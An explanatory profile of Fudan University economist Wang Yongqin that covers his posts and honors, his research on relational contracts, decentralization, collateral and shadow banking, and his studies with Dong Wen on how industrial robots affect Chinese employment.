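# Wang Yongqin (王永钦), economist at Fudan University: career, research and work on robots in China

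## Who is Wang Yongqin, and what posts has he held?

Wang Yongqin (王永钦, or Yongqin Wang in his English publications) is a Chinese economist and a professor at Fudan University's School of Economics in Shanghai. He trained in contract theory, the study of how people design agreements when they cannot observe or enforce everything that matters to them. In his early work, he used it to explain China's growth. Since about 2014 he has worked mostly on debt, bonds and collateral (assets that a borrower pledges and a lender may keep if the borrower does not repay).

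Wang (2024) counts more than 70 papers in *简历*, his Chinese-language CV. Three of them deal with robots or with the wider effect of technology on Chinese workers, which is why a finance economist comes up in discussions of automation. He wrote all three with his doctoral student Dong Wen (董雯), and they appeared in 2020 and 2023 in three of China's leading journals. One is his only paper in *中国社会科学* (Social Sciences in China). He did not include robots among the research interests he listed in 2024, which were economic theory, financial economics (insurance in particular), macro-finance, and the quality of financial and economic development.

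Wang wrote most of the public record of his career himself. He listed his posts in English in *Curriculum Vitae* (2012) and in Chinese in *简历* (2018). These two CVs and the 2024 one agree on the main dates. Short biographies on university and journal websites also agree, but much of their wording closely follows the CVs, so they confirm the dates only weakly.

The CVs have also not been updated consistently. The English one is dated February 2012, but in it he is still "currently organizing" an August 2009 conference, and a book published in November 2009 is listed as forthcoming. Any entry may be years older than the date on the first page.

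### From student to professor at Fudan

Wang received his doctorate in economics from Fudan in June 2004, supervised by Shi Lei (石磊). Shanghai People's Publishing House published a Chinese version of his thesis, *Reputation, Commitment and Organizational Forms*, in September 2005 with the subtitle "a comparative institutional analysis". Wang and Shi also published an article in 2004 on reputation, social trust and family firms.

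Fudan hired him at once. His Chinese CVs list him as a lecturer (讲师) from August 2004, and his English one as an assistant professor from July 2004. These are the same rank, since Chinese universities commonly translate 讲师 as assistant professor. He became associate professor in November 2007 and full professor in December 2014. None of the CVs lists a regular post at any other university.

Wang made two short research visits in 2006. From 18 January to 24 April he was at Queen's University in Kingston, Canada, where he gave a talk on the direction of China's economic reform. He spent October on a French government scholarship at IDEI, an institute for industrial economics in Toulouse that Jean-Jacques Laffont had founded and where Jean Tirole worked. In March 2004, Wang had published a Chinese translation of Laffont and Tirole's book on incentives in procurement and regulation. He later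 taught abroad briefly, at Waseda University in Tokyo in 2007 and at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, where he taught microeconomics in the first months of 2014.

### Yale and Harvard

Wang's longest stay abroad was at Yale, from 1 August 2008 to 31 July 2010. His host was John Geanakoplos, who developed the theory of the leverage cycle. In that theory, lenders lend a large share of an asset's price in good times, which pushes the price up. In bad times they demand much more collateral for the same loan, and the price falls further than the bad news alone justifies. Wang arrived about six weeks before Lehman Brothers failed, and collateral later became one of his main research subjects.

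His position at Yale is less clear. In his English CV, Wang listed it under "visiting" and placed it in the School of Management. In his 2018 and 2024 CVs, he named both the Department of Economics and the School of Management, and described the stay as study abroad funded by the state through the China Scholarship Council. Yet the opening paragraphs of those two CVs describe him as a Yale postdoc. The website of Fudan University's International School of Finance gives his position as postdoctoral researcher in the Economics Department.

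Wang's stay at Yale could have been both "state-funded" and a "postdoc", because "state-funded" only describes who paid. The 2018 CV lists the finance scholar Chen Zhiwu (陈志武) as a host alongside Geanakoplos. Chen taught in the School of Management at the time, which probably explains why two units appear in the accounts. The 2024 CV does not mention Chen. "Postdoc" may mislead readers who take it to mean a first job after the doctorate, because Wang had already been an associate professor at Fudan for nine months when he left for Yale. The safest description is a two-year research stay paid for by the Chinese government. None of these accounts comes from Yale.

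The sources agree that Wang spent 2016–2017 in Harvard's economics department as a senior visiting scholar under the Fulbright program, the US government's academic exchange. His host was Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts. Hart's best-known idea is that no contract can cover every eventuality, so it matters who owns the assets and can therefore decide what the contract leaves open. Contract theory was Wang's first field, and he had published on incomplete contracts in 2012.

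### Research centers and the present post

At Fudan, Wang has belonged to several bodies besides the School of Economics. His oldest such affiliation is with the China Center for Economic Studies (中国经济研究中心). In 2012 he listed the center before the school under his name, and in 2024 he still used it as his postal address. While at Yale, he helped organize the August 2009 conference on institutions and economic development, which Fudan and Yale held jointly.

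By October 2018 he was also director of the 绿庭新兴金融业态研究中心, a center for research on new forms of finance. The center's English name is the Fudan-Greencourt Institute for Emerging Financial Markets in *Yongqin Wang*, a biography on the website of a journal he helps to edit, and the "Green Courtyard New Financial Business Model Research Center", a literal translation, in the Fudan-TSE Research Institute of Innovation and Digital Economy's *Yongqin Wang*. He was also deputy director of the School of Economics' "985 platform", named after Project 985, a state program that gave extra money to a few dozen leading universities.

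The innovation institute, whose name is translated literally here, is a joint institute of Fudan and the Toulouse School of Economics. Its page lists Wang on the research team but gives no start date or description of his duties. The biography there is old, listing just over 40 articles and eight books, compared with more than 70 articles and ten books in his 2024 CV.

Wang is also a "professor by courtesy" (礼聘教授) at Fudan's International School of Finance. This is a second title for a scholar whose main job is in another part of the university, and it usually involves some teaching or collaboration but no separate full-time post. According to his own list of courses, Wang taught macroeconomics to the school's MBA students every autumn from 2019 to 2022, and a banking course in 2022.

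Wang's staff profile, Fudan University's *王永钦*, lists a newer administrative post, executive dean (执行院长) of the university's financial research institute (金融研究院). An executive dean at a Chinese university usually runs an institute from day to day, often under a more senior dean. A copy of the profile from May 2026 lists the same title, so he held the post at least until then.

It is unclear when he took up the post. In his June 2024 CV, Wang still described himself as director of the Greencourt center and did not mention the institute. If that CV was up to date, he was appointed between mid-2024 and May 2026. The profile's wording suggests the earlier part of that period. Apart from the titles, its text repeats the 2024 CV almost word for word, including the number of papers in each journal, even though the newest item listed on the page dates from September 2025. Someone seems to have changed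 the titles and left the rest alone. This evidence is thin, and his 2012 CV shows that he does not always correct old lines promptly. The profile also omits the Greencourt directorship. He may have given it up, or the new post may only have replaced it in the text.

The institute's place within Fudan is also a little unclear. The profile places it under the university, but Fudan's list of research staff (*研究人员*) includes a deputy dean of a 金融研究院 (finance research institute) inside the School of Economics. If these are the same institute, Wang's post is within his own school.

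### Editing and advising

Wang is an associate editor of the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures*, which covers the systems that clear and settle payments and trades. This is the only one of his editorial posts that an outside source confirms. In Chinese, he calls himself the journal's 副主编, which can mean either deputy editor or associate editor. The journal's own list, *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures Editorial Board*, shows him as one of 23 associate editors, many of them from central banks and regulators, and shows someone else as deputy editor. The editor-in-chief is Manmohan Singh, an economist known for his work on collateral, whose book on the subject Wang translated into Chinese in 2022.

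Wang himself is the only source for his Chinese roles. In 2024 he listed himself as a deputy editor (副主编) of *金融学季刊*, a finance quarterly, and an editorial board member of *复旦金融评论* (Fudan Financial Review). He was an associate editor of *世界经济文汇* (World Economic Papers) by 2012. He has also reviewed grant applications for Hong Kong's Research Grants Council and judged the Pushan Prize of the China Society of World Economics.

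Outside the universities, he sits on the expert committee of the Shanghai Financial Court and is a researcher at the development research center of the Shandong provincial government. By his account, the General Office of the Communist Party's Central Committee passed his report on developing the bond market to national leaders in January 2013. In 2021 it took up another, on guarding against systemic financial risk during the pandemic, and a national leader wrote comments on it. These reports are internal documents, so outsiders can't check how much influence they had.

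### Teaching and translation

Wang's teaching, like his research, shifted toward finance. He taught advanced microeconomics to doctoral students from 2004 and game theory, in English, to undergraduates. In 2006 and 2007 he taught development economics in a joint program with the University of California. His list of courses doesn't include microeconomics after 2014 and has more finance from then on. He was also a main member of the team behind a course on the contemporary Chinese economy that won national "first-class" status, and he shared a top Shanghai teaching award in 2022 and a second-class national one.

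Several of Wang's undergraduates published in leading Chinese journals before they graduated, which is rare in economics. Bao Te (包特), one of his earliest undergraduates, earned a doctorate in Amsterdam, became a tenured associate professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and has been one of Wang's most frequent co-authors. Wang's list of doctoral students begins in 2016 and includes Dong Wen, his co-author on the robot papers, under 2018.

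Wang began translating books before he finished his doctorate. The first, published in 2002, was a book on bank regulation by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole. His 2024 CV lists 15 translations, though one is actually an English-language reprint of a textbook. Most date from 2002 to 2009 and are close to his own interests in those years. They include Tirole's *The Theory of Corporate Finance*, Jörgen Weibull's book on evolutionary game theory and Thomas Schelling's on strategies of commitment. After a long gap, two more appeared in 2022, Singh's book on collateral and a short guide to central banking by Joseph Wang.

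### Titles and honors

Like most Chinese academic biographies, Wang's opens with a list of state titles. The best known is from the Changjiang (Yangtze River) Scholars Program, which the Ministry of Education has run since 1998. Universities nominate candidates, and the ministry selects scholars, who receive an allowance for a fixed term and usually keep the prestige after it ends. The senior title is "distinguished professor" (特聘教授). The program later added a "young scholar" title for people at an earlier stage.

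Wang dates his young-scholar title to 2018, though his CV from October that year does not list it. He has since received a higher title, and in 2024 he described himself as a distinguished professor of a "national-level talent program" without naming the program. His Fudan University profile identifies it as the Changjiang program, so both almost certainly refer to the same award. Neither source includes the year he received it.

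He is also "chief expert" (首席专家), or lead researcher, on a national major project. Major projects are among the largest and most competitive research grants from the National Social Science Fund, the main state source of money for social science in China. Wang won his in 2022 to study how to improve China's financial structure. His first grant from the fund, in 2005, was 60,000 yuan for work on law, finance and family firms.

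Wang received most of his other general honors between 2007 and 2013. Fudan gave him an award for young teachers in 2007, and the Ministry of Education selected him for its New Century Excellent Talents program in 2008. In 2011 he entered Shanghai's Pujiang talent program, which gave him 100,000 yuan for research, and the School of Economics named him an outstanding teacher of graduate students. He was one of the city's "new talents" in social science for 2012–2013.

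In the opening paragraph of the 2018 CV, Wang claimed prizes in both the seventh and eighth rounds of a Shanghai award for research on Deng Xiaoping Theory. The itemized list further down included only the seventh, and by 2024 the eighth was no longer in the opening paragraph either.

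## What has he found about institutions and finance?

China grew fast for decades after 1978 with few secure property rights or courts that enforced contracts, both of which economists commonly consider necessary for growth. In *Economic Research Journal* (经济研究) in June 2006, Wang argued that this was possible because people kept their agreements when they expected to go on dealing with one another, often in several markets at once. He extended the idea in a 2008 article with Li Ming (李明) and in his 2009 book 《大转型》 ("The Great Transformation"). In *Demystifying the Chinese Miracle* (2013), written in English, he argued that such ties, particularly between the state and business, can make up for flawed markets while a country grows mainly by investing in existing technology.

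### Agreements without courts

A relational contract is an agreement that the parties keep because they value their continuing relationship. *China at the Crossroads*, a 2006 survey by Wang and four Fudan colleagues, compares it with a contract that a court enforces, using a framework by the economist John Shuhe Li. A judge needs facts that an outsider can verify, and a country has to pay for laws and courts before the first case comes up, but extending them to one more trader then costs little. Relationships cost little to start because two people who have traded for years only need to know how each of them behaved, but every new partner needs watching.

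Wang built the formal model that Li's work lacked and added a factor, the number of markets that the two parties share. His typical case is a landlord and a tenant in a poor farming economy. The tenant works for the landlord, borrows money and buys grain from him, and splits the risk of a bad harvest with him through sharecropping. An interlinked contract is one bargain covering several such markets, so cheating in one puts the gains in all of them at risk.

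An example with invented numbers shows why the link matters. Suppose a tenant values receiving 1 yuan every year from next year on at 4 yuan today, and his landlord is considering lending him 50 yuan. Access to such loans is worth 10 yuan a year to the tenant, so losing it by defaulting would cost him 40 yuan. He would do better to keep the 50 yuan, and a landlord who foresees this won't lend.

The tenant's job is safer. He could gain 30 yuan by taking his pay in advance and leaving the work undone, but the job is worth 20 yuan a year to him, or 80 yuan today. If the landlord will end both arrangements when the tenant cheats in either, the tenant's best way to cheat is to cheat in both at once. He would then gain 80 yuan and lose 120, so he repays the loan.

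| Arrangement (invented numbers, in yuan) | Gain from cheating once | Value today of what he loses | Does he cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan alone | 50 | 4 × 10 = 40 | Yes |
| Job alone | 30 | 4 × 20 = 80 | No |
| Loan and job linked | 80 | 4 × 30 = 120 | No |
| Linked, but another employer offers work worth 12 a year | 80 | 4 × 18 = 72 | Yes |

Economists usually write the condition for keeping an agreement as G ≤ S × δ/(1 − δ), where G is the one-time gain from cheating, S is the yearly value of the relationship, and δ is the value today of 1 yuan due next year. In the example δ is 0.8, which gives the multiplier of 4. Linking two markets adds their Gs together and their Ss together. This helps here because the job meets the condition with 50 yuan to spare, while the loan misses it by only 10. Linking two arrangements like the loan wouldn't help, because both fall short.

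The last row of the table shows the effect of wider markets. With another employer nearby, the tenant has less to lose by falling out with the landlord. The job is still just sustainable on its own (a loss of 32 against a gain of 30), but it can no longer support the loan.

### From the work unit to the market

Wang saw China's planned economy as full of interlinked contracts. Many people spent their whole lives in one place and one organization, and their work unit provided goods, insurance, finance and education as well as a job. They had few opportunities elsewhere, and household registration made it hard to move. Russia's "shock therapy" broke up such relationships almost overnight, long before courts and formal contracts could replace them. China's gradual reform left these relationships in place, so people could keep trading while formal institutions were still missing. In later chapters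 of the English book, Wang applied the same analysis to East Asian industrial policy and to township and village enterprises, the rural firms that drove much of China's early growth.

The 2006 survey uses the film *The Story of Qiu Ju* to show why courts fit badly into such a society. After a village head kicks her husband, Qiu Ju goes to great lengths to bring a case against him. During the case she has a dangerous labor, and the village head gets her to a distant hospital on a snowy night. She goes to thank him with gifts just as the police arrive to take him away, and she is distraught. The law dealt with a single injury, but Qiu Ju depended on the village head for much else.

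These arrangements also have drawbacks. A small circle can enforce promises partly because it excludes outsiders, but this exclusion also protects members' profits from competition, limits other people's chances of moving up and leaves room for corruption. Wang and his colleagues thought the problem was especially serious in China, where personal connections grew up inside a political hierarchy. These connections made deals easier to enforce, but they also let powerful people steer resources to themselves.

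Countries also do not move smoothly from relationships to rules. Relationships may weaken before the courts are ready, and the five authors read the East Asian crisis of the late 1990s as an example of this. A country can also keep relying on relationships for too long. Rachel Kranton had shown that when most people trade within relationships, the open market has few traders and is hard to search, so everyone has a reason to keep doing so. Wang and his colleagues suggested that this had happened in Japan, with its lifetime employment and close ties between banks and firms.

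### How strong is the evidence?

Some findings by other economists fit the theory. McMillan and Woodruff found that credit based on relationships mattered for Vietnamese firms and their customers when legal enforcement was weak. Mulligan and Shleifer found more regulation in more populous US states, as one would expect if rules have a high fixed cost.

The evidence is more mixed on whether connections lose value as markets develop. Knight and Yueh found that social connections were more valuable in China's private firms than in its state firms, and concluded that they would matter more as the private sector grew. Wang and his colleagues objected that Knight and Yueh had not shown the difference to be statistically significant. Two of those colleagues, Lu Ming (陆铭) and Zhang Yuan (章元), co-wrote a study which found that family networks did less to protect rural households from poverty where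 markets were more developed. But its sample was entirely rural and mostly poor, and Wang and his colleagues treated it as one more case rather than a general answer.

The accounts of Japan and the Asian crisis are weaker support for the theory because they explain events that had already happened. The survey offers no way to measure when an economy has outgrown its relationships, so the theory can fit a country that is in crisis, stagnating or still growing.

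Qian Yingyi and Barry Weingast's rival explanation of China's growth emphasizes decentralization, which made local governments compete for investment and gave them a stake in markets. Wang and his colleagues accepted that this explained how the central government made its promises to local governments credible, but thought it left promises between firms and between individuals unexplained.

Yang Xiaokai, writing with Jeffrey Sachs and others, was more pessimistic about gradual reform. He argued that China had grown by copying the technology and institutions of richer countries, and that further growth would require constitutional reform. He thought gradualism had bought off vested interests in the short run but had perhaps done more harm in the long run. Justin Yifu Lin replied that growth had to come first. The five authors were closer to Lin's view, arguing that education mattered more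 than democracy in the early stages of development. Yang's objection is still serious for Wang's theory, since people who profit from closed relationships have good reason to resist the courts that would replace those relationships.

### The gains and costs of decentralization

In 2007, Wang and the same four colleagues, including Zhang Yan (张晏) and Chen Zhao (陈钊), published an article in *Economic Research Journal* on the gains and losses from decentralization. The article won a second prize in Shanghai's award for research on Deng Xiaoping Theory. They had already set out the argument in their 2006 survey.

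China gave local governments more control over money and economic decisions, but the central government kept the power to promote and dismiss officials. It judged them largely by economic growth, and Li Hongbin and Zhou Li-An found that officials with better growth records were more likely to win promotion. Local officials competed to please their superiors, who compared neighboring local governments as voters can in a democracy. Blanchard and Shleifer argued that Russia's central government was too weak to give local officials the same motive.

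Wang and his colleagues used contract theory to explain the harms of this competition. A company can reward its managers for profit, but a government has many tasks, including schools, health care and the environment, and officials who advance by raising GDP will neglect these. The competition also rewards officials for holding back their neighbors, for example by keeping out goods from the next province. It is a poor test of effort when officials start from very different positions. Those in poor inland areas had little chance of beating the coast, so some would stop trying or turn to corruption.

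Money from the central government did not even out fiscal differences between areas. The five cite a study of 2,815 counties, which found that urban areas received about two and a half times as much per person in tax rebates as rural areas in 2002. In another study, covering 1994 to 2000, these rebates and related transfers accounted for about a fifth of the fiscal inequality between counties.

Other parts of the case were less certain. Early research found that China's domestic market was splitting into protected local markets, but most later studies found that it was becoming more integrated. The five authors acknowledged this but argued that officials still had a motive to protect local firms. Two studies of decentralization and growth before 1992 reached opposite conclusions. Zhang Yan and Gong Liutang (龚六堂) found that decentralization had a positive effect on growth after the 1994 tax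 reform, mainly in the richer east.

The survey also contains an "impossibility theorem" that income gaps cannot narrow in the first stage of a transition to markets. The argument is that people who held power under planning keep it and turn it into income by setting rules, manipulating prices, exploiting inside information or jumping queues. In a footnote, the authors said they were very cautious about whether the theorem was true and that Lu Ming was responsible for any errors in it.

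They wanted to keep decentralization but recommended putting less weight on the growth contest and reducing the resources that local governments control directly.

### From relationships to collateral

In February 2012, a year and a half after leaving Yale, Wang still listed his research interests as the Chinese economy, development economics and microeconomic theory. His earlier writing on finance included a 2004 article on Japan's financial system and a 2011 article on housing bubbles. His output shifted toward finance in 2014, when he published a book on the companies through which Chinese local governments borrow and a co-written article on firms that guarantee each other's loans. *Journal of Financial Research* (金融研究) chose the article as its best paper of the year.

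As in the village, the underlying problem was why a borrower would keep his promise. The tenant repays because he needs the landlord. A borrower who has pledged collateral repays, even if the lender is a stranger, because the lender can otherwise take the asset. The 2006 survey had already connected finance to the earlier theory, predicting that economies with little specialization would rely on banks, relatives and friends for credit, and would need impersonal financial markets as they developed.

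A lender must be able to seize and sell collateral, so the law helps determine which assets a borrower can usefully pledge. Wang's 2023 essay on this subject proposed a minimal framework, based on collateral, for how the rule of law affects finance and development. In 2022 he and his doctoral student Xue Xiaoyang (薛笑阳) used China's bond market to study how better legal institutions affect the quality of finance. Bonds are useful for this because their prices reflect what investors expect to recover if the issuer defaults.

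Patents are harder to use as collateral, since a lender can't store an invention or easily resell it. Wang and four co-authors studied this use of patents in a 2024 article in *Journal of Corporate Finance*. A firm has to disclose an invention to patent it, and many firms prefer to keep theirs secret. Being able to borrow against a patent gives these firms a reason to patent their inventions instead.

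Collateral also affects the price of the asset itself, as in the leverage cycle that Wang's Yale host described. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an investor has 20 yuan and lenders require a 20% down payment on bonds. She can buy 100 yuan worth. If lenders raise the requirement to 40%, the same 20 yuan buys only 50 yuan worth, and she has to sell half her bonds. When many investors sell at once, the price falls, the remaining collateral is worth less and lenders become even more cautious. In 2019 Wang and Xu Hongxun (徐鸿恂) studied how leverage affects asset prices through a natural experiment in China's bond market, an outside change that allows a comparison much like a planned trial.

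A central bank can use the same mechanism deliberately. Banks borrow from it against bonds, and it decides which bonds to accept as collateral. Once a bond qualifies, banks want it for the interest and for the borrowing it makes possible. They should therefore pay more for it, which should let its issuer borrow more cheaply. Economists call this the collateral channel of monetary policy. Wang and Wu Xian (吴娴), then an undergraduate, studied it in China in another 2019 article.

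### Companies that act as banks

Some of Wang's finance research looks at credit that bypasses the formal rules. In *Shadow banking of non-financial firms*, Du, Li and Wang (2023) studied companies that borrow in order to lend to other companies. This is a form of shadow banking, which is lending that works like bank credit but takes place outside regulated bank loans. State-controlled firms in China get bank credit more easily, while private firms, especially small and medium-sized ones, often struggle to get it. This allows arbitrage, in which a favored firm takes a cheap bank loan and lends the money at a higher rate.

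Yangzijiang Shipbuilding earned about a quarter of its 2011 profits from lending, according to VoxChina's *Shadow Banking Activities of Non-Financial Firms in China*. In an entrusted loan, China's central bank requires a financial institution to act as intermediary between the company that lends and the company that borrows. Direct re-lending has no such intermediary, which makes it harder for regulators to see. Moody's estimated in 2013 that informal lending without a financial agent made up about 17% of Chinese shadow banking.

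Companies rarely announce that they are re-lending, so the three economists had to infer it. They used a sample of court cases to describe the terms of loans between companies, then used four empirical strategies to look for abnormal relationships between items in firms' financial accounts. A manufacturer that borrows to expand should end up with more equipment or stock, whereas one that re-lends should end up with more money owed to it.

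Court cases cover only loans that led to a dispute, so they probably overstate how often re-lending goes wrong. Accounts also cover ordinary business, but an unusual pattern in them may have another cause, such as generous credit to customers. The two kinds of evidence are more convincing together than either is alone. Du and colleagues interpret re-lending as a response to unequal access to bank credit. If they are right, a ban would leave that inequality in place and could cut off small firms that have nowhere else to borrow.

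In 2015, Wang published a study that used consolidated balance sheets to detect shadow banking by Chinese companies. In 2017, he, Du and Li compared such lending across transition economies.

### When the state stands behind the market

People may also be less likely to keep a promise if they expect someone to rescue them when they break it. Economists say a borrower has a soft budget constraint if it can overspend and count on a bailout. The 2006 survey by Wang and his colleagues repeated Qian and Gérard Roland's argument that decentralization hardens budget constraints, because local governments competing for investment have little reason to prop up failing state firms.

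Ten years later, Wang, Chen Yinghui (陈映辉) and Du used financial-market evidence to study soft budget constraints and the risk that local governments would default. If investors expect the central government to cover local debts, a reckless local government can borrow almost as cheaply as a careful one, and the market no longer disciplines either. The article won a first prize in Shanghai's social science awards in 2018, the highest of the Shanghai research prizes that Wang lists for his work on institutions and finance.

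He found a related problem in the Chinese stock market, where a group of state-backed investors known as the "national team" buys shares to support prices, most famously during the 2015 crash. Wang, Tri Vi Dang and Wei Li concluded that these purchases make share prices less informative, meaning that prices reflect less of what investors know about a company's prospects. The *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis* had accepted their article by 2024. Government support may calm a panic, but it also makes it harder to tell a sound company from one whose share price depends on the state.

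Wang has also returned to his first subject. He wrote a 2024 article with Te Bao and Yun Dai on how overconfidence leads people to leave contracts incomplete. In a paper with Hanming Fang and Wei Li, he studied the effects of long-standing trading relationships in the market for repos, short-term loans in which the borrower sells a bond and promises to buy it back. The lender holds the bond as collateral, so in principle it should matter little who the borrower is. The three economists called the effects of these relationships "the good, the bad, and the ugly" in their title. The paper won a first prize for best paper at the 2023 China finance annual conference.

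## How did he come to study robots, and what did he find?

Before 2019, Wang wrote about workers only occasionally, including in two articles that were not about machines. In 2008 he and Jiang Yujun (蒋宇俊) published one on how people's choice of occupation and the movement of skilled workers relate to regional gaps in development. In the other, from 2016, he and Gao Xin (高鑫) analyzed the politics behind China's "dual structure", its split between a modern and a traditional economy, and linked it to public goods, the labor market and tax rates.

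The earliest mention of robots in Wang's 2024 CV is a talk he gave in November 2019 on how the rise of robots affects China's labor market. He gave it in a parallel session of a national conference on institutional economics at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangdong, where his keynote speech was on institutions, finance and development. In October 2020, he and Dong Wen published an article with almost the same title as the talk, which *Economic Research Journal* featured on its cover. The article won a second prize in Shanghai's philosophy and social science awards in 2023, the year their other two papers appeared.

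Wang does not explain in his CV why he began studying robots. None of the 16 research projects he lists has labor or robots in its title, and he does not include labor among his research interests. The national grant he received in 2020, the year of his first robot paper, was for work on liquidity and default risk in China's bond and money markets.

### Measuring a firm's exposure to robots

China's stock of industrial robots grew by an average of 34% a year from 2011 to 2019 and became the world's largest in 2016, according to *工业机器人如何影响中国劳动力市场？*, another study of robots and Chinese jobs. In 2019, China installed about 140,000 robots, or 37% of the world total. An industrial robot here means a reprogrammable, automatically controlled machine for factory tasks such as welding and assembly.

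Robot figures usually come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that counts robots by country, industry and year, but not by firm. Listed Chinese companies publish details of their staff, but usually not the number of robots they own. To link the two sets of data, Wang and Dong adapted a method that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had used for local labor markets in the United States.

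Wang and Dong began with robot penetration, the number of robots in an industry divided by its number of workers in a base year, 2010. Fixing the base year matters because robots may themselves reduce the workforce. If they had divided by the current number of workers, layoffs would have raised penetration even in a year when the industry bought no robots.

They then adjusted the industry figure for each firm, since a company with many people on the production line has more work that a robot could do:

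Robot exposure = (firm's share of production workers in 2011 ÷ median share among manufacturing firms in 2011) × (robots in the industry this year ÷ workers in the industry in 2010)

A hypothetical car-parts maker is in an industry that has 6,000 robots this year and had 400,000 workers in 2010, so penetration is 15 robots per 1,000 workers. In 2011, 72% of the firm's staff worked in production, compared with 60% at the median manufacturer. The firm's exposure is 72/60 × 15, or 18. A competitor with 45% of its staff in production has an exposure of 45/60 × 15, or 11.25.

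The formula would give the first firm the higher exposure even if it owned no robots and the competitor owned 200. Each firm's ratio also stays at its 2011 value, so a 10% increase in the industry's robots raises exposure by 10% at both firms. Because all the percentage change over time comes from the industry, anything else that happened to the same industries in the same years, such as a fall in export orders, could look like an effect of robots.

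Other researchers have used firm-level robot measures for different purposes, including finance. Qiao, Ge and colleagues found in *机器人技术冲击与股票风险定价* that Chinese manufacturers with higher robot penetration later had higher stock returns, which they interpreted as compensation for the risks of upgrading.

### Separating robots from other causes

Industries buy robots for reasons that can also affect employment. A booming industry may buy robots while hiring more people, which would make robots look good for jobs, while a struggling one may buy them to save money during layoffs that would have happened anyway.

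Wang and Dong dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that separates the effect of robots from other causes that move with them. Their instrument was robot use in the same industries in the United States. A labor shortage in Guangdong doesn't lead American car plants to buy robots, so if the same industries automate in both countries, the likely reason is that the technology for their kind of work has improved.

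The calculation has two steps, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose that a 10% higher American penetration goes with 8% higher exposure and 1.44% lower employment among Chinese firms in the same industry. Dividing 1.44 by 8 gives 0.18, so employment falls by 0.18% for each 1% of extra exposure that the American figures predict.

This works only if American robots affect Chinese employment solely through Chinese robots, which trade makes doubtful. Robots can make American goods cheaper, drawing customers away from Chinese exporters, which would make the estimated job losses too large. They can also increase American output and with it the demand for Chinese components, which would make the estimated losses too small.

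### Who loses work?

Wang and Dong found that a 1% rise in robot exposure reduced a firm's demand for labor by 0.18%, the figure used in the example. If the invented car-parts maker has 5,000 employees and its exposure rises by 10%, it would employ about 90 fewer people than it otherwise would.

The estimate compares more exposed firms with less exposed ones, so multiplying it by China's total number of factory workers would not give the number of jobs lost nationally. A worker who leaves one company may join another, perhaps one that makes or maintains robots.

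They also found job polarization, meaning that employment grew at the high and low ends of the skill range relative to the middle. *The Impact of Industrial Robot Adoption on Labor Force Structure*, which covers listed manufacturers from 2011 to 2019, reports the same pattern, with robots mostly creating work for high-skilled and low-skilled employees and mostly replacing those in between. This gives the finding some support, but both papers combine industry-level robot figures with the accounts of much the same companies, so they could share the same errors.

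Other studies of Chinese firms find the heaviest losses among less educated workers. Tian Gaoliang, Shi Nuo and Liu Xiaofeng (2023), in *智能制造与劳动力成本粘性*, found that firms using robots cut labor costs more readily when business got worse, by shedding workers with little education rather than by lowering pay. Lin Ling, Zeng Haijian and Xiang Qiuhua, in *机器人兴起对地区养老保险收入的影响*, found that robots lowered both hiring and wages at listed companies, with the worst effects on production staff and the less educated. They also found that when a province's robot penetration rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between provinces), the income of its pension fund for urban employees fell by about 10%.

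Part of the disagreement may come from how economists define "skill". A machine operator who left school at 16 is low-skilled by education but may be middle-skilled by occupation, above a cleaner or a courier. The loss of that job therefore counts as polarization in one study and as harm to the least skilled in another.

Wei Jiahui, Gu Naihua and Ji Xiangyu (2025), in *工业机器人应用引致了中国劳动技能结构两极化吗？*, studied people who had moved out of routine industrial jobs. About 79% of them went to other industries, into work that takes less time to learn. Low-skilled employment can therefore grow even if robots create no low-skilled jobs in factories. Robots also reduced the skill that the remaining routine jobs required, and pay, respect at work and chances of promotion all became more unequal.

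### From firms to incomes and tasks

In *Of Machines and Men*, Wang and Dong (2023) studied how robots affect the incomes of Chinese workers. This goes beyond a firm's staff numbers, which don't show how much its former employees earn afterwards. *The Journal of World Economy* also made the paper a cover article.

Their third paper, in *中国社会科学*, covers the whole labor market and technology in general. Wang's CV lists it in issue 12 of 2023, while an index of Chinese journals gives issue 11. By then Dong had a post at the Shanghai University of International Business and Economics.

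The paper's main idea is task-biased technological change, technical progress that changes the demand for particular tasks and therefore for the workers who do them. This explains growth at the bottom of the job market better than an older theory, which holds that technology simply favors skilled workers. The older theory explains why graduates earn more, but it predicts that everyone else should lose ground. Bookkeeping, for example, takes training, but it follows fixed rules and is easy to automate. Machines have more trouble cleaning hotel rooms, a job that takes little training, because every room is slightly different.

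Wang and Dong applied this to China by building indicators of the mix of tasks in the labor market, how heavily jobs depend on particular tasks, and the creation of new kinds of work. They found that since 2010 China has had job polarization, an uneven distribution of new occupations, and higher pay for occupational skills. They concluded that task-biased technological change was an important cause.

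Other causes also contributed in those years. Manufacturing's share of urban employment held up until about 2013 and then fell, while services grew. Richer households spend more on restaurants, deliveries and care whether or not factories automate, which alone would add jobs at the low end. The task indicators make a technological explanation plausible, but the same trends would probably have appeared to some degree without robots.

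### Why do other economists find gains?

Studies of robots in China disagree even on whether the effect is good or bad. Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang used a survey that followed the same households for several years, and estimated each city's exposure to robots from the industries it had before robots arrived. They summarized their work in VoxChina's *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*

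For *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, Freeman, Liu and colleagues had records of the robots that individual firms imported from 2001 to 2012, data that Wang and Dong lacked. *Analysis of the Effects and Heterogeneity of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* compares companies with and without robots in a 2016–2018 survey of employers and their staff. In *How Robots Reshape Urban Labor Market*, Wei Xiahai, Zhang Peikang and Du Yuhong asked whether migrants find work in cities with many robots.

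| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Dong, 2020 | Listed manufacturers with more or less exposure | Labor demand down 0.18% per 1% of exposure |
| VoxChina (Giuntella, Lu and Tianyi Wang) | People in more or less exposed cities | Employment down 7% and hourly earnings down 8% per standard deviation of exposure |
| Freeman and colleagues | Firms that did or did not employ imported robots | Employment, productivity and average wages up |
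| *Analysis of the Effects and Heterogeneity* | Firms with and without robots | Average pay 15.7% higher, share of production workers 14% lower |
| Wei, Zhang and Du | Migrants in cities with more or fewer robots | Better chance of finding work, mainly in non-routine tasks |

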